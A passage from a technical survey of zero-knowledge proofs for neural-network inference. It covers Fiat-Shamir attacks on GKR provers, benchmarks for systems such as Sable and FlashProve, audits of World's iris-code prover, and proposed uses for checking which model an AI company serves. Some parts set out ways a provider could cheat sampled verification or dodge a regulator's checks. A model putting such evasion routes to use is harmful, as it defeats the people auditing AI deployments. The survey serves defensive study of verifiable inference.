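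Some protocols don't need the random-oracle model. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, explains that researchers can sometimes identify a concrete property of the hash function that is enough for soundness. Ruta Jawale, Yael Tauman Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang did this for sumcheck and GKR in 2021. They constructed hash functions whose security rests on a strong form of a standard cryptographic assumption, that noisy linear equations are hard to solve.

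Their result covers computations where the verifier knows the whole input, so it doesn't conflict with the attack on GKR with a committed input. It also doesn't cover most neural network provers, because these commit to rounding values and often to the weights. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, add that results of this kind have limited practical use and that the hash functions are often too slow.

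Khovratovich and colleagues suggest preventing the circuit from computing the hash, either by using a deeper hash function or by having the server commit to some intermediate values, which makes the circuit shallower. They don't know whether this is enough. Arnon and Yogev object that the verifier also has to evaluate the hash, so a hash function harder to compute than the circuit would take the verifier longer than running the circuit.

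They propose a puzzle that takes long to solve and little time to check:

1. The server hashes the statement and its first message, which gives a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which has to take more computation than the whole circuit.
3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution together, which gives the challenge.

The circuit is too small to solve the puzzle. The server can't pass the solution in as an input either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input.

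To solve the puzzle, the server must build a tree of hashes over a long list and open randomly selected entries. An ordinary puzzle, where the server looks for an input whose hash starts with enough zeros, wouldn't work because a lucky guess sometimes solves it at once.

For a large model, the puzzle would add a noticeable but acceptable delay. Running Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens takes 6 × 10^14 multiplications. A SHA-256 hash takes about 27,000, so a circuit of that size could compute about 2 × 10^10 hashes. The server would have to compute more hashes than that to solve the puzzle, which would take about 20 seconds at a billion per second. A hash function that needs fewer gates would require a longer puzzle.

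Arnon and Yogev prove their version secure in a model where circuits can query the random oracle, but only for protocols with three messages. GKR has many more messages and doesn't fit their model for other reasons too, so they regard their theorem as evidence, but not proof, that the repair works for GKR.

### When the circuit is an agreed network

When a client verifies a known model, the published weight commitment and digest of the constants fix the network before the request, so the server can't substitute C*. For the attack to work, the agreed network would itself have to compute the hash and the commitment and build its output from them exactly as C* does, and training doesn't produce such a network by accident. The non-adaptive versions of the attack need a circuit that runs arbitrary programs exactly, which an ordinary network doesn't do.

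Some networks can't compute the hash. For example, a SafetyNets network with three squarings computes polynomials of degree at most 8 in its input, which is far too low for a cryptographic hash function. A deep ReLU network is more capable, because ReLU and integer weights can imitate logic gates. A provider that keeps its weights secret could in principle design them for the attack instead of training them.

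Sable's commitments would make this much harder. Its server commits to the results of the rounding and activation steps before it learns any challenge. If a hash were built from such steps, its intermediate results would be among the committed data, so the network would have to compute a commitment to part of its own computation. Khovratovich and colleagues say their attack depends on the GKR prover not committing to the full computation. This is a good reason to think such systems resist the known attack, but it doesn't prove that they are secure.

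The version with an equivalent circuit is a greater concern when the server's operator also writes the circuit. Someone who converts a model into a circuit could hide the extra steps in it, and testing would not reveal them because the outputs are always right. An auditor has to read the circuit or regenerate it from the published model. This is another reason for Solberg's rule that the server must never supply the digest of the circuit's constants.

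The hash can't be kept out of the circuit when a second proof compresses the first, because the second circuit has to run the first proof's verifier, which recomputes the challenges by hashing. The same is true of a zkVM, which is designed to run any program, including one that computes hashes. An honest verifier circuit doesn't have the structure of C*, but its security depends on the assumption that the hash function and the circuit don't interact in some other harmful way.

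## How large a model can sumcheck-based systems now prove?

In 2021, zkCNN could prove the output of an image network with about 15 million parameters. By November 2026, Sable could prove replies from language models with about 32 billion parameters on a single GPU.

### From image networks to 13 billion parameters

zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one classification by VGG16. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, which settles disputes about training by running it again, cites a figure of more than 8 minutes for 20 images from the zkCNN paper as a sign that such proofs scale badly.

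zkLLM brought the approach to large language models in 2024. Its largest reported run, according to Solberg, was LLaMa-2-13B on 2,048 tokens, which took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU. The prover also has to commit to the weights once, which took another 986 seconds. These times may be too low for a sound system, since zkLLM's public code doesn't tie its proofs to the weights.

### What made larger proofs practical

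Interest in sumcheck-based provers has revived since about 2023, partly because of the lookup argument Lasso and Jolt, which builds on it. They showed that a prover could do most of its work with sumchecks and large structured tables.

Provers also moved to smaller fields. An 8-bit weight takes 32 bytes as a field element in zkLLM and zkGPT, but only 4 bytes in Sable.

GPU programs for proof systems had mostly sped up elliptic-curve operations and Fourier transforms. Newer ones run the sumcheck rounds on the GPU too.

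### Whole replies instead of single tokens

Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT proves an inference of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, 279 and 185 times faster than two earlier systems. They also report 15.8 seconds for zkLLM, which runs on a GPU, on the same model. Solberg points out that they don't state the number of tokens, and Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token.

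A long reply is harder to prove because a language model generates each token from all the earlier ones. A circuit that repeated the whole computation for every token would grow with the square of the text's length. DeepProve, a system by Gailly and colleagues, instead certifies the finished sequence.

Sable does this in a single pass over the text. A token's scores depend only on the tokens before it, so the prover can feed the prompt and the finished reply through the network together. It then proves that each token in the reply is the one the model would have generated. A 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply take one pass over 1,099 tokens, because the last token of the reply is not needed as input.

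DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Gailly and colleagues say this is 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also aims to prove whole models, with a reusable proof for each kind of operation.

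### Sable: 32 billion parameters on one GPU

Solberg measured Sable with three models on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU with 96 GB of memory. Two are Qwen3 models, which are newer than Qwen2.5. One of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of its weights.

| Model | Text proved | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
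| Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

These times leave out the one-time commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of compiling GPU programs on a new machine. The texts were mostly random tokens, but a Wikipedia prompt took the same time, because the prover does the same work whatever the values are.

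Four texts of 4,096 tokens take only 2.7 times as long as one, since they share the work on the weights. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 1.57 times as long as the four because attention has to compare four times as many pairs of tokens.

Text length limits Sable more than the number of layers does. The committed values for 16,384 tokens would fill about 2.4 terabytes, so the prover goes through the network layer by layer, once to commit to the values and once to prove them, and recomputes each layer's values when it needs them. Adding layers therefore makes proving take longer but hardly increases the GPU memory needed.

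Memory use grows with text length, from 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens to 72 GiB for 16,384. In tests with only four layers, the system ran out of memory on both a text of 32,768 tokens and a batch of eight 4,096-token texts. Current language models often accept much longer prompts.

### FlashProve: 400 billion parameters, 16 billion at a time

FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, proves Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Solberg describes the protocol as interactive oracle proofs over a 64-bit field, with error-correcting codes and hash trees. In an interactive oracle proof, the verifier reads only a few positions of each long message from the prover. Such a proof can contain sumchecks, as Sable's does, but Solberg names neither sumcheck nor GKR among FlashProve's components. FlashProve is a useful comparison for sumcheck-based systems, but there is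 no good basis for counting it as one.

The figure of 400 billion also overstates the computation, because Maverick is a mixture of experts and uses about 16 billion parameters (4%) per token. The prover still has to commit to all the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

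On one H100 GPU, the prover handles 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 input tokens a second. By default, each proof covers only one generated token, the one after the 1,024-token window, so the GPU proves one new token about every nine seconds. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens that aren't the model's first choice. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed between this policy and the default.

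Each FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and verifying it takes 21 seconds with one processor thread and still takes 17 with 24. FlashProve doesn't handle contexts longer than 1,024 tokens, random sampling or models that aren't mixtures of experts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Even so, FlashProve is much faster than earlier attempts at this scale. By Anthropic's account, the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its batched rate. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for a different model but hasn't published its code.

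Anthropic's team and its academic collaborators proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Proving time per parameter and token

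Solberg compares the systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, or 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. For the mixtures of experts, Solberg counts only the parameters that each token uses.

| System and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | GPU | Time per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
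| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | 13.0 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 30.2 ps |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 0.56 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48 ps |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.75 ps |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 6.27 ps |

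Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on this measure, but part of the gain comes from the hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. Dividing the speedup by 3.5 to adjust for the core count alone reduces it to 11 to 18 times.

zkLLM and FlashProve also hide the weights, which takes extra work, while Sable's proofs would eventually reveal them. FlashProve therefore does more than Sable's dense proofs in a similar time. On the other hand, it works on short texts, where attention takes little computation. At 16,384 tokens, attention is about half of Sable's work.

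The systems also differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule. With FlashProve, the client can't check the sampling, and a reply that the server has cut short still passes verification.

Measuring proving time per parameter favours large dense models. Sable takes about nine times as long per parameter for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for Qwen2.5-32B, because attention and the work on the weight commitment don't shrink when each token uses fewer experts. Small models also take longer per parameter. If DeepProve's GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, its rate of 174 tokens a minute comes to about 2,800 picoseconds per parameter per token. Different hardware may explain some of this gap, but GPT-2's layers are also narrower than Qwen2.5-32B's (768 numbers wide compared with 5,120), so it has roughly seven times as many rounding and activation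 steps for each weight.

### How much slower is proving than running the model?

Sable proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Solberg's serving engine for the integer model processes the same tokens in 1.86 seconds, so proving takes 50 times as long. For the two larger workloads, it takes 45 and 41 times as long. SGLang, a widely used engine, does the same work as Solberg's engine in about 1.06 seconds with the model in an 8-bit floating-point format, and proving takes about 90 times as long as that.

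A slow baseline makes the overhead look smaller. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead factor is only 17 for 4,096 tokens, mainly because Solberg's engine generates tokens five times more slowly with that model than with Qwen3-32B. The factor is 41 when the baseline is processing the prompt alone.

The overhead also depends on the mix of prompt and reply, because a GPU processes a prompt much faster than it generates a reply. Solberg's workloads contain only 16 generated tokens. When a request has the GPU to itself, Solberg's engine needs about 20 seconds to process 4,096 prompt tokens and generate 512 more. Proving all 4,608 tokens at Sable's usual rate would take about 104 seconds, or about five times as long. But a provider normally serves many requests at once. In a batch of 32, each such request takes about 2.4 seconds of GPU time, which brings the overhead back to about 43 times.

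FlashProve's overhead is about 72× on average and 94× at the heaviest load its developers tested. Their baseline is vLLM, another common engine, running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s, and they count time per GPU. The baseline measures prompt processing, a demanding comparison for the prover.

If the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. In a batch of four, a 4,096-token proof costs 4.4 cents. The price might suit an occasional audit, but proving every request would take dozens of extra GPUs for each one serving customers.

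### What the integer model loses

All these figures are for integer models, which don't behave exactly like the originals. Solberg compared them with the 16-bit floating-point versions on WikiText-2, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and on GSM8K (school mathematics problems):

| Model | Same most likely next token | Increase in perplexity | MMLU, integer and original | GSM8K, integer and original |
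|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% and 83.2% | 88.0% and 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% and 81.8% | 92.2% and 93.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% and 79.6% | 91.4% and 92.7% |

Ordinary 8-bit formats lose less accuracy. An 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original at 95.5% of positions and raises perplexity by only 0.7%. Gailly and colleagues say that DeepProve causes no significant loss of accuracy, but the models it proves are much smaller.

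Some of the loss can be avoided without lengthening the proof. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg chose separately for each group of attention heads how to divide the available precision between queries and keys. This removed 53% of the excess perplexity for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

Perplexity can also miss changes in behaviour. On the mathematics problems, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way. The integer version got 89.2% of those 527 answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct answers.

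A provider that serves the floating-point model generally can't prove its replies afterwards with an integer model. FlashProve's integer model picks a different next token from the 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in a thousand tries if the differences were independent. Ticong reports a test of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, in which none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have failed the strict check on all 192. The optional policy tolerates such differences, but it also gives a dishonest provider more room to change a reply.

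The provider can instead serve the integer model itself. For one request at a time, Solberg's engine runs at 27.5 tokens a second, slightly faster than SGLang's 25.3 with 8-bit floating point. With 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79% of SGLang's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Counting both reading and generation, its throughput is about 58% of SGLang's.

Inputs for which the integer model is undefined seem to be rare. Solberg found none in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but someone who knows the weights could still search for one.

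### Checking samples of the floating-point computation

FlashProve-Next, Song's preprint, is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. The provider serves the model in floating point as usual and proves only a random sample of the work:

1. While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
2. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record, and a hash selects blocks at random. Blocks that take more computation are more likely to come up.
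3. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output is within a rounding tolerance of the exact result for the recorded inputs.

Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer as they do between a floating-point model and an integer one. The proof also hides the weights.

The guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Song takes 105 random samples from each of three categories of work. If the provider goes over the limit in one category, the samples miss the cheating with probability at most 2^-105. The provider can retry with new hashes, but even 2^64 attempts give it only about a 2^-41 chance of passing. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples per category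 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Song also lists ways to cheat that the samples may not catch. In one, the provider sets the internal values for the prompt to zero after the first few layers, which could save about 70% of the prompt's computation. Song considers this too exotic to defend against and hasn't measured how much it would harm the replies. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could save another 34 to 55% of the computation by dropping small attention weights, if the verifier sees only the outputs. Checking one more value from each softmax reduces that saving to between 19 and 37%.

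Song's main complete test used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Generating the 8 MiB proof took 450.2 seconds on a GPU. The test used a weaker setting with 153 samples, an outside source of randomness and an error bound of 2^-20. Song says that part of the argument that this version's proof hides the weights is still an open problem. Tests on larger models covered only parts of the system, so they give little evidence about how far the method scales.

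## Where have these proofs been used outside research?

Few organisations say publicly that they use these proofs in a product, and even fewer say who checks the proofs. The best-documented case is World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin. Its developers wrote a GKR prover for users' phones, but it handles an image-processing step, not a trained neural network. Most of the other examples are open-source tools or announcements from companies that haven't released their code.

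### Iris codes on users' phones

World wants to give each person one digital identity. A device called the Orb photographs the person's eyes, and software turns the images into iris codes, which are long strings of bits. Servers compare these with the codes of existing users so that nobody can sign up twice. When World changes the software, it needs a new code for every existing user, but it doesn't want to collect their eye images to compute one.

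The developers therefore keep the images on the phone. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025), an audit that World's developers commissioned, describes the process:

1. The Orb sends the image to the user's phone and supplies a commitment to it.
2. The phone proves that both the old iris code and the new one match the image.
3. World's server checks the proofs against the Orb's commitment and the two codes.

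The user is the prover here and the company is the verifier, the reverse of the usual arrangement in cloud computing. The proofs cover only the step from image to code. World relies on the Orb to make sure the image shows a real person's eye.

The prover is Remainder, made by Modulus Labs. For this task it uses Hyrax, a version of GKR that hides the prover's messages in elliptic-curve commitments. Remainder proves a matrix product with sumcheck and uses Papini and Haböck's lookup argument for steps that aren't polynomials. An iris code comes from fixed filters instead of trained weights, so the computation resembles a single convolutional layer followed by a threshold.

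The auditors found a critical flaw in the verifier, which never checked that a proof contained all its parts. A cheating user could leave some out and prove only part of the circuit. A user could also submit the proof for one eye twice, because nothing distinguished left from right. The auditors found no security problem in the hashing. World's server also generates the circuit itself, so a user can't substitute one that computes its own challenges, which the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues requires.

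Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) covers a further step that hides the iris code from World too. The phone splits the code into three shares and sends each to a different server. The servers compare codes without storing any whole code in one place. Another proof shows that the phone computed the shares correctly.

This step had a wraparound problem because the shares use arithmetic modulo 2^16, while the proof uses a field with a prime r of about 254 bits. An entry of −1 in the code should become 65,535 in the shares. In the field it is r − 1, which is a multiple of 2^16, so the circuit turned it into 0 and honest users got wrong shares. The circuit also didn't limit the size of the random number the phone chose for each split, so a dishonest user could choose one that was too large, produce wrong shares and sign up several times. Finally, the verifier didn't check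 that the two proofs were about the same iris code, so a user could have proved one code correct and shared another.

The developers fixed all nine issues found in this audit by March 2025. The auditors still considered the verifier incomplete and recommended another audit once it was finished and running in World's system.

It is less clear how many phones have produced such proofs. In December 2024, Modulus Labs joined Tools for Humanity, which develops World's technology. Crowdfund Insider's *Modulus Labs Joins World Contributor Tools for Humanity* (2024) relays the company's claims that thousands of Orbs were already making the commitments and that a library for World's app generated proofs in "mere minutes". Least Authority audited the code but not its installation in the app. World doesn't seem to have confirmed since the 2024 announcement that its app uses Remainder.

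World's use of another prover, ProveKit, is better documented. According to The Block (2026), ProveKit has been part of World ID, the project's identity service, since an early-access release in April 2026, and World published the code in September. A phone can use it to prove to a bar or website that its owner is over 18 without showing an identity document or revealing anything else. ProveKit proves claims about documents, so its use isn't evidence that anyone uses proofs of neural networks.

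### Software that anyone can run

World also publishes Remainder as a general tool. The first example in Worldcoin's *Quickstart* proves that multiplying (1, 2, 3, 4) by (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry gives (5, 12, 21, 32). The example's verifier takes some of its settings from the prover, which is harmless in a tutorial where one program acts as both. The auditors of the iris-code system treated a similar shortcut as a flaw, because the verifier let the user choose even the hash function.

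Modulus Labs first tested Remainder on decision forests. A decision tree classifies an input by checking a series of conditions, such as whether a feature exceeds 5, and a forest combines the results of many trees. Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Intelligence*, proved the results of 128 trees of height 9 on 128 inputs in under 54 seconds. Proving took about 0.003 seconds per tree for each input, 180 times as long as running the forest on an ordinary processor without a proof.

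Part of the speed comes from merging claims in stages, which made proving 40 to 60% faster for Arsenis and colleagues. To merge 12 claims about a table of a million entries, the line method can need a polynomial of degree 220. Merging in stages uses overlaps between the points the claims are about. If the 12 points agree in 15 of their 20 coordinates, the curve through them is constant in those 15, and the degree is at most 55. The forest was a benchmark, and nobody outside the company had to rely on the result.

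Polyhedra, a company co-founded by Tiancheng Xie, who also worked on Libra, develops the GKR prover Expander. Its compiler zkPyTorch turns models written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into circuits for Expander. In its press release, Polyhedra (2025) reports that one processor core proves an image classification by VGG16 in about 2.2 seconds and one token of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 150 seconds. At the Llama 3 rate, a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours on one core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technical review by an IT company, notes that the accompanying preprint describes no experimental setup.

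Polyhedra's release describes only possible uses, such as sharing medical decisions without exposing patients' data, and names no customer. Polyhedra's *EXPchain* (2024) presents a blockchain that would use Expander to verify AI applications. Anyone who relied on Expander before January 2026 used a version with the flaw that OtterSec reported. JSTprove, a toolkit from Inference Labs, also uses Expander to generate proofs for neural networks that developers supply, but its availability isn't evidence that anyone depends on the proofs.

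Lagrange Labs released the code of DeepProve, including the circuits, prover and verifier, in June 2026. The software reads the file formats in which developers usually publish language models. In its press release the company claims more than 12 million proofs, but we can't tell from that total who checked them, or how many were for language models rather than much smaller networks. The company also says that verification takes milliseconds, while Gailly and colleagues, some of whom work there, measured at least a second for language models. Lagrange (2025) says that it has offered the system to "the environments in which it matters most", which is too vague to count as a documented use.

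Lagrange's release also mentions the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems were then due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act doesn't require cryptographic proofs.

Anthropic released FlashProve's code as a prototype and has announced no deployment. According to Help Net Security, people outside Anthropic can run the prover on a machine with one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of main memory. They download Llama 4 Maverick's weights separately. A client who only checks replies needs a 6.5 MB commitment and one proof per request.

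The known outside users of these tools are mostly researchers who measured or attacked them, such as Xia and colleagues and OtterSec. GKR is used more widely in blockchain proof systems, where it proves hashes and table lookups instead of neural networks. Belling, Soleimanian and Begassat, who work on the blockchain Linea, use it to prove one type of hash about ten times faster than a general-purpose SNARK. zkSecurity audited a new version of OpenVM, a zkVM, that uses GKR for its lookups.

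### Attestable's announcement

The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and said it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it said others had considered impossible. Its technical post makes more limited claims. According to the noze review, Attestable calls its measurements alpha results, and its system supports texts of up to 16,000 tokens and converts matrix products to integers. The test model, Gemma 4 31B, accepts texts 16 times as long.

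Attestable's reported speeds are plausible. They are 53 tokens a second for one long text and 77 for a batch of four shorter ones, on one H100. Sable, with a model of about the same size, reaches 41 and 65 on a GPU that Solberg considers roughly equal. Attestable's proof sizes are more surprising, at 4 to 8 MiB compared with 239 to 346 MiB for Sable's two workloads, and verification takes well under a second. A second proof that compresses the first could explain this, but Attestable doesn't name its proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so it isn't clear whether the system uses sumcheck.

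As of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that would let an outsider repeat the tests. A client can't yet judge what an accepted proof would mean.

Companies that need some evidence about their AI systems now have options other than these proofs. Some cloud services use hardware attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the code it is running, as Slalom's enclave does. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, gives a machine the credentials it needs only after the machine passes this check. The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Nvidia says its H100's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Many companies have only logs, which can show that a request took place but not which weights produced the answer.

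### No live verifiers

Every system here with a public proof method works without live interaction. Remainder, Expander, DeepProve and FlashProve use hashes to generate the challenges and produce finished proofs. Attestable's proof sizes and checking times suggest that its proofs are also non-interactive. Systems that rely on the client's own randomness, such as Slalom and Maverick, are research prototypes.

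Non-interactive proofs are convenient for these uses. A phone can send its proof in one message instead of staying connected through every round, and a blockchain has no secret randomness for drawing challenges. But World could in principle have used live challenges, since its servers are online during an upgrade and nobody else needs to be convinced. By deriving its challenges from hashes instead, it accepted the risks of the Fiat-Shamir transform.

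### Proposed uses in AI oversight

An outside evaluator who tests a model can't currently confirm that the company later serves the same model to its customers. FlashProve's developers present their system partly as an answer to this problem. A check could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights before the test.
2. It proves each of its test answers against this commitment.
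3. After release, it regularly commits to a record of all the replies it has sent.
4. The evaluator picks some of these at random, and the company proves them against the commitment to the weights.

The company has to commit to its record before it learns which replies the evaluator will check. Otherwise it could run the tested model only for those replies.

Proving only a random sample of replies would make this affordable. At FlashProve's average overhead of 72 times, proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing bill. If one reply in a hundred came from a different model, a random sample of 459 replies would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The company would also have to serve the integer model.

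Even then, the evaluator would know only that the weights hadn't changed. Companies also use hidden instructions and separate filters that block dangerous requests. The proof would have to cover these too, or a company could remove a filter after the test without failing any check.

Others want regulators to check that only approved models run. A regulator could publish a list of commitments to approved models and require every proof to refer to one of them. This would work for the replies that the regulator checks, but an operator could run an unapproved model on other machines and never produce a proof for it. The regulator would also need to know which chips the operator has and whether the declared work accounts for their running time.

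Checking compliance with rules about training would need a different kind of proof. The systems Xia and colleagues measured cover inference, single fine-tuning steps and the training of small networks, so none could show that a company trained a frontier model within an agreed limit.
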